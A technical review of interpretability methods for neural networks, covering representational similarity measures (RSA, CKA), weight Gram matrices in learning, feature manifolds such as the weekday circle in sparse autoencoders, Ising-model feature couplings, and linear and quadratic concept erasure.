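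G determines the result of a probe for every property of the recorded inputs, whereas a single probe tests only one. The same result applies to RSA. The squared distance between inputs i and k, divided by d, is Gᵢᵢ − 2Gᵢₖ + Gₖₖ, so the distances contain everything in G except the position of the origin.

The theorem assumes that the noise is Gaussian and equally strong in all directions, or that the data have been rescaled to make it so, and that the readout has access to all dimensions. These are reasonable idealisations for a brain region. A language model's activations contain no comparable noise when the same text goes in twice. The nearest equivalent is variation unrelated to the property, such as topic and wording when the property is honesty. This variation is rarely equal in all directions, so distances computed without rescaling can mislead researchers about which properties are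 easy to read. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte extend the result to nonlinear readouts, arguing that a system able to tell any two inputs apart could look up the right answer for each. But a lookup table isn't guaranteed to work on new inputs, which are usually the ones that matter for a safety monitor.

### Many feature sets, one table

The same framework gives a reason not to treat any particular list of features as the right one. Neuroscientists commonly test a theory about what a brain region represents in one of three ways. Encoding models predict each neuron's response as a weighted sum of proposed features. Pattern-component models calculate the probability of the data, assuming the responses follow a Gaussian distribution with a given G. RSA compares distances. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte show that all three are tests of claims about G. In their simulations, the three methods were also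 similarly accurate for choosing between theories. Pattern-component models did best, as expected, because the simulated data met their assumptions exactly.

The result is surprising for encoding models because they appear to test features. Suppose the columns of a matrix M give each proposed feature's value on every input, and Ω describes how strongly the features' weights vary and covary across neurons. The model then predicts the table G = MΩMᵀ, and infinitely many combinations of M and Ω give the same G. For example, two correlated features of equal strength can predict the same table as two uncorrelated features of unequal strength. If a model built on "animal" and "large" outperforms its rivals, we can conclude that its G is better, but not that the brain uses "animal" and "large" as separate features, because some mixture of the two would predict the data equally well.

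Ω is part of an encoding model's hypothesis. Researchers usually fit these models with a penalty on large weights, which amounts to assuming a particular Ω. Without a penalty, the model tests only which subspace the responses lie in. Once there are as many features as inputs, that subspace includes every possible pattern of responses to those inputs, and all such models make identical predictions.

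Defenders of individual directions can reasonably reply that features are sparse, and that an SAE uses this assumption to choose between feature sets that fit equally well. The similarity table also contains the information an SAE needs, since anyone who has the table could reconstruct a rotated copy of X, train an SAE on it, and get the same activity levels and correspondingly rotated directions. The argument from G is therefore convincing only to the extent that one doubts that features are sparse.

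The covariance XᵀX/n, by contrast, stays the same size however many inputs there are, and no SAE could recover sparse activity levels from it alone. Theorems about how much XXᵀ preserves therefore don't support using covariances as units of explanation.

### CKA as an average over readouts

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, connect CKA to readouts without assuming noise. Choose a target z, with one number for each of M inputs. In each network, find the weights w that make the readout Xw match z as closely as possible, subject to a penalty on the weights:

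maximise (1/M) zᵀXw − (b/2)‖w‖².

The solution is w = Xᵀz/(bM), so up to a constant the readout is XXᵀz in the first network and YYᵀz in the second. Their inner product is zᵀXXᵀYYᵀz. If the entries of z are uncorrelated with variance 1, the average of this inner product over all targets is tr(XXᵀYYᵀ), the numerator of CKA. Dividing by the geometric mean of the two readouts' average inner products with themselves gives CKA.

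Other similarity scores correspond to other penalties. Penalising the size of the readout's output instead of its weights gives CCA. The choice of penalty explains the difference in the earlier table. A readout with unpenalised weights can amplify a low-variance dimension as much as it needs to, so stretching the representation doesn't change the CCA score. Penalising large weights makes low-variance dimensions harder to use.

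The derivation also links CKA to single directions. If z labels half of the inputs +1 and the other half −1, then Xᵀz/M is half the difference between the two class means, which is the same kind of vector that Arditi and colleagues used to control refusal. CKA therefore measures how well two networks' difference-in-means readouts agree, averaged over every way of labelling the inputs.

The main limit of this result is that most of those labellings are arbitrary. In the toy example with dimension 1 doubled, overall CKA is 0.91. The two networks' readouts for a against b have a cosine of 0.94, but those for c against the rest have a cosine of 0.69. A researcher who cares about one rare property could find high CKA between two networks that represent it quite differently. Harvey and colleagues suggest replacing the average with a fixed set of relevant targets, or with the best or worst case.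 The best and worst cases are simple to compute because they are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of ½(K_X K_Y + K_Y K_X), where K_X and K_Y are the two networks' similarity tables, rescaled according to the penalty.

They also compare these scores with the Procrustes distance, which is the distance left after rotating one cloud of activations onto the other as closely as possible. A small Procrustes distance guarantees that the average readouts are similar. The reverse holds only if the difference between the two similarity tables is concentrated in few dimensions. When it is spread over many, the readouts can agree well on average while the clouds have noticeably different shapes. All these results concern what information a linear readout could recover, and they don't show whether the network uses that information. Two networks can have high CKA and still behave differently.

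### Second-order structure in learning

Another argument for second-order statistics comes from training. A layer with weights W maps its input activation h to z = Wh before any nonlinearity. Entry (i, j) of the Gram matrix WᵀW is the inner product of the weights leaving dimensions i and j of h, and it is large when the two dimensions affect the next layer in similar ways.

*Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2022) proposes that training makes WᵀW proportional to the average gradient outer product. The gradient of the network's output with respect to h measures how much a small change in each dimension of h would alter the output. Multiplying this gradient by its own transpose and averaging over the training data gives a second moment of gradients, which is largest along the directions to which the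 output is most sensitive. If the proposal is right, a layer learns features by amplifying the directions that the output depends on.

The two matrices are related by the chain rule. The gradient with respect to h is Wᵀ times the gradient with respect to z, so the average gradient outer product equals WᵀAW, where A is the same kind of average taken at z. This would be exactly proportional to WᵀW if A were a multiple of the identity matrix, but in general A need not be. Radhakrishnan and colleagues prove proportionality for large ensembles of networks trained one layer at a time and for networks in which the layer being trained starts at zero. For ordinary training, they rely on experiments. In networks with five hidden layers trained on 121 classification tasks, the median correlation between the matrices was above 0.85. On four tasks involving photographs of faces, such as detecting a smile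 or a necktie, the first-layer correlation was at least 0.97.

The matrix can show what a network relies on. One network detected lipstick with 90.8% accuracy, but its first-layer WᵀW gave the most weight to pixels around the eyes. When the researchers replaced the lips in every test photograph with those of one person, accuracy fell by 3.7 percentage points. When they replaced the eyes, it fell by 27.2 points, to little better than chance, so the matrix had correctly predicted the effect of an intervention. However, the researchers read only the diagonal of the matrix, which assigns one number to each pixel. This works because individual pixels are meaningful, while most axes of a language model's residual stream are not.

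The same matrix can also show when a network learns something. In another experiment, Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a network on 500 images of aeroplanes and 53 of trucks, each with a small star in the corner whose colour indicated the class. The network reached almost perfect training accuracy while test accuracy was still about 80%. With further training, the weight in the first-layer matrix shifted to the star and test accuracy rose to 99.4%.

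Cha, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Gram Matrix Captures Sequential Feature Linearization in Deep Networks*, replace the conjecture about proportionality with an identity that always holds. For a loss L, the chain rule gives

(∇ₕL)hᵀ = Wᵀ(∇_W L).

The left side describes how the activation would have to change to reduce the loss, and the right side contains the change that training makes to the weights. A small step of gradient descent with learning rate γ therefore changes WᵀW by approximately −γ[(∇ₕL)hᵀ + h(∇ₕL)ᵀ]. The second moment of the activations, hhᵀ, would change in the same way if training could move the activation itself a small step downhill. In experiments, this predicted change had a correlation of 0.98 with the actual change in WᵀW, compared with 0.71 for the average gradient outer product.

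Cha and colleagues also tested whether the rest of the gradient matters. They split each update into a part that changes the weight Gram matrix, WᵀW, and a part that leaves it unchanged, then trained three-layer networks with only the first part. These networks did at least as well as normally trained ones on three standard image datasets and slightly worse on CIFAR-100, which is harder. So for small image classifiers, nearly all of the useful learning signal is in the part of the update that changes WᵀW, but nobody has shown this for a large language model.

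Training acts on Gram matrices, but it does not follow that explanations should consist of them. Cha and colleagues find that a linear function of the activations predicts the correct answer increasingly well as training proceeds and from one layer to the next. This is a second-order account of why linear probes work. It partly supports both sides, because training can act on relations between dimensions and, as a result, produce single directions that are easy to read.

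### Do different models converge?

If relations matter more than axes, networks that learn about the same world should have closely matching similarity tables even though their axes differ. Kornblith and colleagues found early evidence for this when they used CKA to match corresponding layers of networks trained from different random starting points, which earlier methods had failed to do. Wider networks were also more alike. However, networks trained on different datasets were similar only in their early layers.

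Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) turned such findings into a general claim in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They argue that as models become larger and learn more tasks, their tables of similarities between inputs converge, including between models of images and models of text. They propose that this happens because all of these models learn from observations of the same underlying reality. In an idealised version, the similarity between two observations depends on how much more often they occur together than they would by chance, regardless of whether a model encounters them as pictures or as words. To test the hypothesis, Huh and colleagues gave images to vision models and the matching captions to language models, and measured how many nearest neighbours the two had in common. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the best scores were only about 0.16 on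 a scale from 0 to 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong or weak agreement.

Later tests support a narrower claim. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Jha, Zhang and colleagues translated text representations from one model's space into another's without any matched examples, which requires the two spaces to have similar internal structure. All of their models learned from text, however, so the result is only weak evidence of convergence between text and images. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger, Wen and Brbić found that greater width and depth can raise similarity scores by themselves, much as the small number of inputs kept CKA at 0.70 or above in the toy example. After they corrected for this with shuffled baselines, most of the apparent convergence in global scores disappeared, but agreement about which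 inputs are nearest neighbours remained. Models may therefore come to share local neighbourhoods but not the overall arrangement.

Networks that learn the same task in the same world can also have different similarity tables. *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (Halvagal, Lee and Chung, 2026) compares two networks that learned to solve a maze. Their architectures were identical up to the output, but one learned with DQN, which estimates how much reward each action will lead to, and the other with PPO, which adjusts the choice of action directly. The paper uses RSA to examine which positions each network represented as similar.

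The DQN network grouped positions that are equivalent under a symmetry of the maze, such as mirror-image corridors at the same distance from the goal. The PPO network grouped positions with the same best move. Only 5% of the pairs with the same best move were also equivalent by symmetry, so overlap between the two groupings cannot explain PPO's pattern. A third algorithm, SARSA, collects its training data as PPO does but estimates rewards as DQN does. Its pattern of similarities resembled DQN's, which suggests that the difference comes from the learning objective rather than from how the data is collected.

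These findings weaken the convergence hypothesis but strengthen the case for similarity as a unit of explanation. The two networks chose the same moves, and the similarity tables showed what each had treated as equivalent. This difference also seems to affect transfer. On a selection of Atari games, algorithms whose representations reflected the environment's symmetries transferred better to new tasks. Language models given a navigation problem showed either pattern, depending on how the prompt described it. A model's similarity structure evidently depends on the objective and even the wording of the task, so a shared world is not enough to determine it.

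### Can relations fix content?

Showing that two systems have the same similarity structure does not settle whether they represent the same things. Philosophers debated this question long before anyone could compare language models. Paul Churchland proposed a state-space semantics, in which a concept is a position in a space of neural activity and two people's concepts are similar if their positions are. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore replied in *Holism* (1992) that positions are comparable only if the axes are the same. They argued that identifying the axes by what they represent presupposes the content the theory was supposed to explain, while identifying them by neurons means that no two brains share a space.

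Churchland answered in 1998 by no longer using the axes of activation space to define concepts. On his revised view, a concept gets its content from its position relative to other concepts, so two brains can have the same arrangement of concepts even if their individual neurons don't correspond. He relied on work by Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell, who had trained small networks to classify colours. The distances between activations for different colours were highly correlated across networks, even when the networks had different input formats and numbers of hidden units. This was essentially RSA, which neuroscientists introduced ten years later.

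Fodor and Lepore did not think this helped, because a point's location relative to other points shows what it represents only if we already know what some of the others represent. In the toy matrix, inputs a and b are equally far from c, so exchanging them leaves every distance unchanged. We therefore can't work out from the distances alone which point is the French statement and which is the English question. We need information from outside the table to identify at least one of them.

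Churchland's best answer, developed in *Plato's Camera* (2012), compares a state space to a map. An unlabeled map can match only one stretch of coastline if the coastline is irregular enough. Doubling dimension 1 of the toy matrix changes the squared distances to 5, 1 and 4. Because all three differ, there is only one way to match the points to the inputs. Real networks represent a vast number of inputs in irregular arrangements, so ambiguities like the one between a and b should be much rarer. The translation experiment by Jha and colleagues supports this, because it recovered the correspondence between two models' spaces from structure alone.

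But that experiment matched one model to another. Matching a model to the world requires deciding which relations in the world count. US states can be compared by shape, size, climate or politics, and each comparison gives a different table of similarities. We can match an unlabelled map to a single coastline only if we already know that the map shows distances on the ground. Churchland's reply therefore works best where the relevant relations are clear, as they are for colour, and is less convincing for concepts such as honesty. RSA and CKA scores can't settle the matter, because both methods give the two systems the same inputs and compare them row by row, which supplies the anchors that Fodor and Lepore asked for.

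## The case for groups of features and the shapes they form

Some researchers accept that networks have feature directions, but think that much of the meaning lies in how a group of directions is arranged and how the network uses the group. They want an explanation that includes both labels and arrangement. Labelling each direction in a dictionary leaves out how the directions are arranged, and a similarity table shows how inputs are arranged but has no labels of its own.

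Jake Mendel made an early case for this view in *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* (Apollo Research, 2024). If you understand an activation space, he argues, you should be able to describe it, using only concepts you understand, well enough for someone else to build a space that works the same way. With an SAE, you could send a description of each feature and its activity on every input, and tell the recipient to give the features random directions. Mendel thinks the copy would be much less useful to a model than the original, even if the SAE were perfect, because it matters where each feature's direction points. You could send the SAE's full table of directions instead, but a giant table that nobody understands explains no more than the network's own weights.

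Related features lie close together when researchers draw their directions as a two-dimensional map, and a feature in a small dictionary often splits into several similar ones in a larger dictionary. The usual account of superposition does not predict this, because if directions overlap only for lack of dimensions in the layer, the pattern of overlaps should be arbitrary. The days of the week even form a circle in calendar order. A shared "day of the week" component could explain why the seven are similar, but not why they are in order. Seven points can be arranged around a circle in 360 orders, not counting rotations and mirror images, and only one of these is the calendar's.

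### The weekday circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, found the circle with a search that did not specify weekdays in advance. They took SAEs trained on GPT-2 and Mistral 7B and grouped dictionary entries whose directions had high cosine similarity. They then rebuilt the activations from each group alone and plotted the result. In both models, one group formed a circle of weekdays and another a circle of months.

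To distinguish such shapes from bundles of simpler features, Engels and colleagues call a feature with several dimensions reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that are either statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be, or never active together, as separate directions for dog breeds would be. Otherwise it is irreducible. A circle is irreducible because knowing its horizontal coordinate narrows the vertical one to two values, so the coordinates aren't independent, and both are non-zero almost everywhere on the circle.

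Some models use the circle to calculate with days. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Moving an early-layer activation to another day's position on the circle changed its answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 also has the circle but answered only 8 prompts correctly, about as many as expected from guessing. A model can therefore represent the days in order without being able to calculate with them, which suggests that the order comes from something other than learning to do this arithmetic.

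### Circles and clusters from word counts

Mendel considers whether the description could also include the correlations between features. A later reviewer of his post on the AI Alignment Forum objects that this concedes the argument, because a full set of correlations nearly determines the arrangement. In the earlier notation, the claim is that co-activation, ZᵀZ, largely fixes the overlaps, FᵀF. Prieto and colleagues tested when this happens, using text in which they knew every feature.

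Their features are the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out common function words. Each data point covers 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs and records only which of the words appear, a format known as a bag of words. An autoencoder of the kind Elhage and colleagues used compresses this list into m dimensions and reconstructs it. If fᵢ is 1 when word i is present and 0 otherwise, and wᵢ is the word's direction, the reconstruction is

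f̂ᵢ = ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σⱼ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ fⱼ + bᵢ),

where the sum runs over all the other words. This sum is the interference. In the original toy models it was noise for the ReLU to remove, but when words are correlated it can help.

Suppose "December" and "Christmas" always appeared together. The network could store both in one dimension, each with a weight of 0.71. When both are present, half of each word's reconstructed value comes from the word itself and half from the other, which add up to the correct value of 1. The squared weights sum to 1, compared with 2 for two separate directions of length 1. But if "December" ever occurs alone, both words are reconstructed at 0.5. A negative bias can suppress the false "Christmas", but it also weakens the reconstruction when "Christmas" is present.

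Sharing directions can also reduce the total squared weight on a larger scale. If the table of covariances between words has rank m or less, the network can reconstruct every word exactly by projecting onto the table's leading eigenvectors, with a total squared weight of m, whereas filtering out interference with a ReLU requires a direction of length about 1 for every word. Real text meets the rank condition only approximately, so networks tend to combine both methods. Sharing becomes more advantageous when dimensions are scarce or when training includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

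The experiments fit this account. With 200 dimensions, the learned directions formed clusters of related words, such as verbs, names and sports. The clusters faded at 800 dimensions but returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay, which is standard in training language models. The months formed a circle because January appears with February and December more often than with August. The leading eigenvectors of the raw word data, computed without a network, showed the same circle.

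Neighbouring words also helped the autoencoder reconstruct individual words. It could hardly reconstruct "Beatles" when that was the only word in the input, but the surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the real passages containing it.

The circle of months can be predicted from how often the words occur together. This answers part of Mendel's challenge while keeping one-dimensional features, since each month still has its own direction. But the evidence comes from small autoencoders and a two-layer transformer trained to list the words it had seen so far. It shows that co-occurrence is enough to produce such shapes, but doesn't establish that co-occurrence produced every shape in large language models.

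### When the shape is part of the computation

Some shapes appear without any correlations in the data. Prieto and colleagues explain them by distinguishing two kinds of feature. A presence-coding feature is a yes-or-no property that a linear classifier can detect, such as whether a token is the word "cat". A value-coding feature is a number that a linear function can read off, such as a latitude or the cosine of an angle.

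To produce value-coding features, they trained a small network to predict which of eight compass directions one US city lies in from another. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so no two cities appeared together more often than any others. The network still learned to represent the cities in the shape of a map, because it uses their coordinates to calculate the direction. A linear probe trained on some of the cities predicted the coordinates of the rest with an R² of 0.98, meaning it explained 98% of their variance. The network's accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when they deleted everything in each city's representation except the map coordinates, and to 22% when they deleted the coordinates instead.

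Value-coding features don't easily meet Olah's requirement that a scaled-up vector represent a more intense version of the same feature. For example, doubling a cosine of 0.62 gives 1.24, which isn't the cosine of any angle.

To decide which explanation applies, Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether a shape matches real patterns of co-activation. This works in their experiments, which isolate one cause at a time, but the weekday circle in a language model may have both causes. Their autoencoders learned a weekday circle from web text, so word counts alone can produce one. Mistral 7B also calculates with its circle. A match with the data's correlations therefore does not rule out that the network uses the shape.

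### Sensible neighbours, poor storage

The same experiments show that a meaningful map can contain badly stored features. Prieto and colleagues selected the words that the autoencoder reconstructed worst, with an R² below 0.3, and found that these also formed semantic clusters. In the 200-dimensional network, science words fell into separate areas for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology, even though the network reconstructed many of them only partially.

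This happens because a rare word can share the directions of the words that usually accompany it. The network then represents the word's topic but keeps little information about whether the word itself was present. A researcher who saw a rare astronomical term among other astronomical terms could conclude that the network represents the term well, when its position reflects only the words that usually accompany it. The same caution applies to maps of SAE features. If a feature labelled "deception" lies near one labelled "lying", that is evidence about what tends to occur together, but not about how accurately the model detects deception in a particular case.

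### Capture, tiling and dilution

If a concept forms a shape, an SAE has to describe it with straight lines. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) study how SAEs do this. They assume that an activation is a sum of points, each from a different manifold, with only a few manifolds active at once. If every manifold is a straight ray from the origin, this assumption reduces to the linear representation hypothesis. They say they use the word "manifold" partly by convention and partly in the hope that it fits.

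A manifold can span more dimensions than it has degrees of freedom. One number, the angle, fixes a position on the weekday circle, but the circle spans a plane. An SAE can represent such a circle in several ways:

| Regime | Dictionary entries used for the manifold | Entries active at one point |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | about as many as the dimensions it spans | all of them, at varying levels |
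| Shattering | many, each for a small region | one or very few |
| Dilution | many, for overlapping regions | several, more than necessary |

In capture, the entries act as coordinate axes for the whole circle. In shattering, there might be one entry for Monday and another for Tuesday. Bhalla and colleagues call both shattering and dilution "tiling" because the entries cover the manifold piece by piece. All three regimes can reconstruct activations well, so you can't tell from a low reconstruction error which one an SAE is in.

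They prove that capture occurs under idealised conditions. For a manifold spanning k dimensions, the dictionary must contain k directions that span the same space, the reconstruction error must be small, and the cosine between any two directions must be below 1/(2k − 1), which is 1/3 for a circle. Real dictionaries probably exceed this limit, since Engels and colleagues found the weekday circle by looking for entries with high cosines. The proof also assumes an ideal encoder rather than the SAE's own. An SAE with a ReLU can only add positive multiples of its directions, so it needs at least three of them to cover a circle around the origin.

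### Couplings between features

When an SAE spreads a manifold over many entries, researchers have to work out which entries belong together. The covariance of their activity levels, the obvious statistic to use, mixes direct links with indirect ones. For example, entries for "hot weather" and "beach holidays" may be correlated only because both accompany "summer".

Bhalla and colleagues therefore use the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. They record only whether each entry is active (sᵢ = 1) or inactive (sᵢ = −1) and fit the probability of each combination as

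p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ),

where the first sum runs over pairs of entries. The number hᵢ accounts for how often entry i is active overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures the link between entries i and j that remains once the model has taken all the other entries into account, and it is zero if there is none. Suppose "summer" has a coupling of 1 with each of the other two entries, which have no direct link, and all three are active half the time. "Hot weather" and "beach holidays" then have a correlation of 0.58 but a coupling of 0. This correction works only if the dictionary contains an entry for whatever connects the two.

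Two entries with a positive coupling tend to be active together, and two with a negative coupling tend to exclude each other. Capture should therefore give mostly positive couplings within a group, shattering should give mostly negative ones, and dilution should give a mixture. Two entries that strongly exclude each other may belong to the same manifold, as "Monday" and "Tuesday" would, so the method groups entries by the size of the coupling and ignores its sign.

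Ordinary correlation is poor at detecting exclusion between rare features. The table below gives both measures for two entries that are each active on 10% of tokens, assuming no other entries matter.

| Tokens on which both are active | Coupling | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.71 | 0.44 |
| 1%, as expected by chance | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% | −0.63 | −0.10 |

Even if the two were never active together, their correlation would fall only to −0.11. For entries active on 1% of tokens, the minimum is −0.01, which would be hard to notice in real data.

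### The synthetic test and Llama 3.1 8B

Bhalla and colleagues first tested the theory on artificial data with 48 known manifolds, six each of eight types, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips. Every data point was a sum of points from four randomly chosen manifolds in a 128-dimensional space. They trained SAEs with 512 entries, allowing between 3 and 25 of them to be active at once.

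The SAEs shattered the manifolds when few entries were active and diluted them when many were. They captured the manifolds best in between, though the best setting depended on the measure. Reconstruction from a small group of entries peaked when about 4 were active, while the Ising couplings separated the manifolds most cleanly at about 8 to 16. Four of these manifolds span about ten dimensions on average, so the higher range is closer to what the theory predicts.

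The couplings also recovered the manifolds from SAEs that had not captured them. However, this was a fairly easy test, because the 48 manifolds span roughly 126 dimensions in total and the 128 available were just about enough to give each manifold its own dimensions. A language model is presumably far more crowded.

The researchers then studied layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta. They collected activations for concepts that vary continuously or in a known pattern, including temperature, age, colour, weekday and year, and trained five types of SAE with 32,768 or 65,536 entries. For each manifold, they selected the most useful entries one at a time and measured how well the group reconstructed it. Reconstruction kept improving as they added entries well beyond the number of dimensions the manifold spans, which means that, on average across SAE types, these SAEs diluted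 the manifolds.

The representation of years is an example of dilution. In most of the SAEs, some entries were active for years ending in a particular digit, and others for years in a particular decade. Each entry has a recognisable meaning, but none represents the sequence of years. Bhalla and colleagues consider dilution the most troublesome regime for interpretability because its mixed couplings don't form clean groups. They also found that different SAEs agreed more closely on the geometry of a manifold than on the individual entries.

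### Five ways to group features

To find out which statistic best identifies the entries of one manifold, Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures on entries whose manifold they already knew:

| Measure | What it compares | Separation of manifolds |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine of decoder directions | where the entries point | failed |
| Pearson correlation | activity levels | failed |
| Pointwise mutual information | co-activation relative to chance | less clear |
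| Conditional co-activation | how often one entry is active when the other is | clear |
| Ising coupling | direct links between on/off states | clear |

This result counts against two simple second-order approaches, because neither the overlap between directions nor the correlation of activity levels was enough to find the groups. Statistics about which entries are active together did find them, and conditional co-activation performed about as well as the much more complex Ising model.

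It isn't obvious why Pearson correlation failed. Its weakness at detecting exclusion can't be the whole reason, because conditional co-activation has a similar weakness. Another possible reason is that activity passes gradually from one entry to the next along a manifold. Where two entries are both active, one rises while the other falls, so their levels need not be correlated.

The comparison was also very small, covering only the top three entries for each of three manifolds (colours, weekdays and temperature), so only nine pairs belonged together. Cosine similarity can still be useful, since Engels and colleagues used it to find the weekday and month circles. They were puzzled that they didn't find more such shapes, and one explanation would be that cosine similarity misses some manifolds.

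Bhalla and colleagues also ran their method on Llama without specifying which concepts to look for. The method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new group for the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text.

### Are the pieces good enough?

Defenders of individual features can reply that tiles are still useful parts. The best example is in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a study of how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks in fixed-width text. The study found ten dictionary features that track the number of characters since the last line break. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. For most counts two features were active, and interpolating between neighbouring features closely approximated the average activations for all 150 counts,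 so the tiles worked as local coordinates.

Features also made the discovery possible. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to study the behaviour without them, by training probes and swapping activations, and made little progress. In hindsight, they had been probing for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly.

But the feature description was complicated, and the geometric one made the mechanism easier to see. The counts lie on a curve that winds through six dimensions. If they lay on a straight line, a linear readout with a threshold could pick out "more than 40 characters" but not "between 35 and 55". The line width lies on a similar curve. Certain attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, rotate one curve relative to the other so that the inner product of the count and width vectors is large when the end of the line is near. In the dictionary, this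 single operation becomes many interactions between separate features, which Gurnee and colleagues call a complexity tax. They regard features and geometry as two descriptions of the same computation, and note that the geometric one takes researchers a lot of time and is practical mainly when the variable is already known.

The case for manifolds is limited because its clearest examples are days, years, temperatures and counts, which have an obvious order. Even ordered quantities don't always follow the pattern. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* examines four of them in three models and finds tiled, one-dimensional curves only where the model can compute the quantity locally from the token's identity. Quantities that require combining information across the text gave higher-dimensional or incoherent shapes. Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) point out in *MAxBench*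 that current methods for fitting curves also need ordered values, so these methods can't yet handle a category like animals. Honesty has no agreed scale either, and nobody knows in advance what shape to look for.

Bhalla and colleagues call grouping SAE features after training "a workaround, not a solution", because features that respond to several things blur the statistics. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a plain-language account of the same work, describes SAEs as still useful but questions whether regrouping their directions is the most efficient approach. The alternative is to learn larger units from the start. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) divides activation space into regions, each with its own mean and a few directions of local variation, so each unit includes a simplified covariance. In the Llama comparison, however, this method explained only about 55% of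 the variance in activations, compared with about 85% for the SAEs.

In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun describe another method, which sorts directions into blocks during training and limits how many blocks can be active at once, so that a whole block represents one concept. On artificial data, it recovered known manifolds better than an SAE did, even when the researchers chose the SAE's best directions in hindsight. In the image model DINOv3, each block could use up to 16 dimensions, but most used the equivalent of only two to four. That range is plausible for pictures of a three-dimensional world but may not carry over to language. Fel and colleagues expect other kinds of model to need methods suited to their own geometry.

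## What covariance carries that averages lose

Researchers compute directions, covariances and manifolds from the same activations, so we can compare how much information each keeps. Averages can lose information at two stages. A linear probe on single activations learns only from the difference between the classes' average activations. A probe that classifies a whole text usually starts from the average activation of its tokens, which discards information before training begins. Covariance recovers some of this information at both stages, though other simple methods often can too.

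### When class means are equal

Suppose activations from class 0 are always 0 on some dimension, while activations from class 1 are −1 or +1 equally often. Both classes have a mean of 0. A logistic regression trained on this dimension learns a weight of zero and gives every activation the same probability.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that when class means are equal, no linear predictor can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss. Convex losses include cross-entropy, the usual loss for training probes. With a convex loss, the average loss over a class is at least as large as the loss at the class's average score, and the average of a linear score is the score of the class mean. A linear predictor therefore can't do better than it would if every activation equaled its class mean. When the means are equal, those activations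 would all be identical, so the predictor could only make a constant guess.

The converse also holds for cross-entropy. If a constant guess is the best linear predictor, the derivative of the loss with respect to the weights is zero at that guess. This derivative is proportional to the difference between the class means, so the means must be equal.

The theorem concerns loss, so a linear classifier can still have above-chance accuracy when the class means are equal. In the example, a threshold at 0.5 classifies all of class 0 and half of class 1 correctly, for an accuracy of 75%, compared with 50% for a constant guess. Logistic regression doesn't find this threshold because its loss is lowest when the weight is zero. The AUROC of a direction can also differ from 0.5 when the means are equal. If class 1 had the value +2 a third of the time and −1 otherwise, its mean would still be 0, but scoring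 activations by their negative value would give an AUROC of 0.67. A trained linear probe's failure is good evidence that the class means are close, but weak evidence that the activations contain no information about the classes.

The theorem also leads to a method for deleting a concept from activations, called least-squares concept erasure (LEACE). It makes the class means equal while moving the activations as little as possible. For two classes and an invertible covariance Σ, the formula reduces to

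x′ = x − δ · δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ),

where δ is the difference between the class means and μ is the overall mean. Every activation moves along δ, but the covariance determines how far. So the least disruptive way to delete first-order information depends on a second-order statistic.

### What quadratic erasure adds

Squaring the dimension in the first example gives 0 for class 0 and 1 for class 1, which separates them perfectly. A general quadratic predictor has the form xᵀAx + bᵀx + c. The first term is a weighted sum of the products xᵢxⱼ, so a quadratic predictor is a linear predictor with those products as extra inputs. The earlier theorem then implies that a quadratic predictor can't beat a constant guess if the classes have equal means and average products, or equivalently, equal means and covariances. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (Quirke and Belrose, 2025) proves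 the corresponding result for polynomials of any degree.

Covariances are harder to erase than means. Quirke and Belrose's method, QLEACE, gives all classes the same mean and covariance by applying a different transformation to each class, which can add new information about the label to higher-order statistics. When they trained two modern image-recognition architectures on images transformed this way, learning was slow at first. After about 16 epochs, the loss suddenly dropped, and the networks finished with a lower loss than networks trained on the original images. A variant that treats all classes alike avoids this problem but leaves some of the covariance information in place. Quirke and Belrose advise caution with every quadratic method they tried. These problems make it hard to test whether a network relies on covariance by deleting it.

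In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) roughly measure how much information language models hold beyond the class means. They took activations from the middle layers of 13 models and equalised the class means with LEACE. They then removed the two directions along which the class variances differed most, the leading eigenvectors of the difference between the class covariances. After each step, they trained a small neural network to recover the concept. The table gives its average accuracy over the 13 models.

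| Concept | Always guessing the commoner class | After equalising means | After also removing two covariance directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 56.0% | 69.3% | 56.3% |
| Gender | 53.9% | 74.3% | 68.7% |
| Safety | 51.0% | 73.2% | 62.5% |

Even when the classes had equal means, a nonlinear probe could still find plenty of signal. For sycophancy, nearly all of that signal lay along two directions. In Mistral 7B, for example, removing them lowered the probe's accuracy from 92.0% to 55.1%, the same as always guessing the more common class. Roughly three-quarters of the signal for gender and half of the signal for safety remained after the same kind of removal. This remaining signal could come from covariance differences along other directions or from higher-order statistics.

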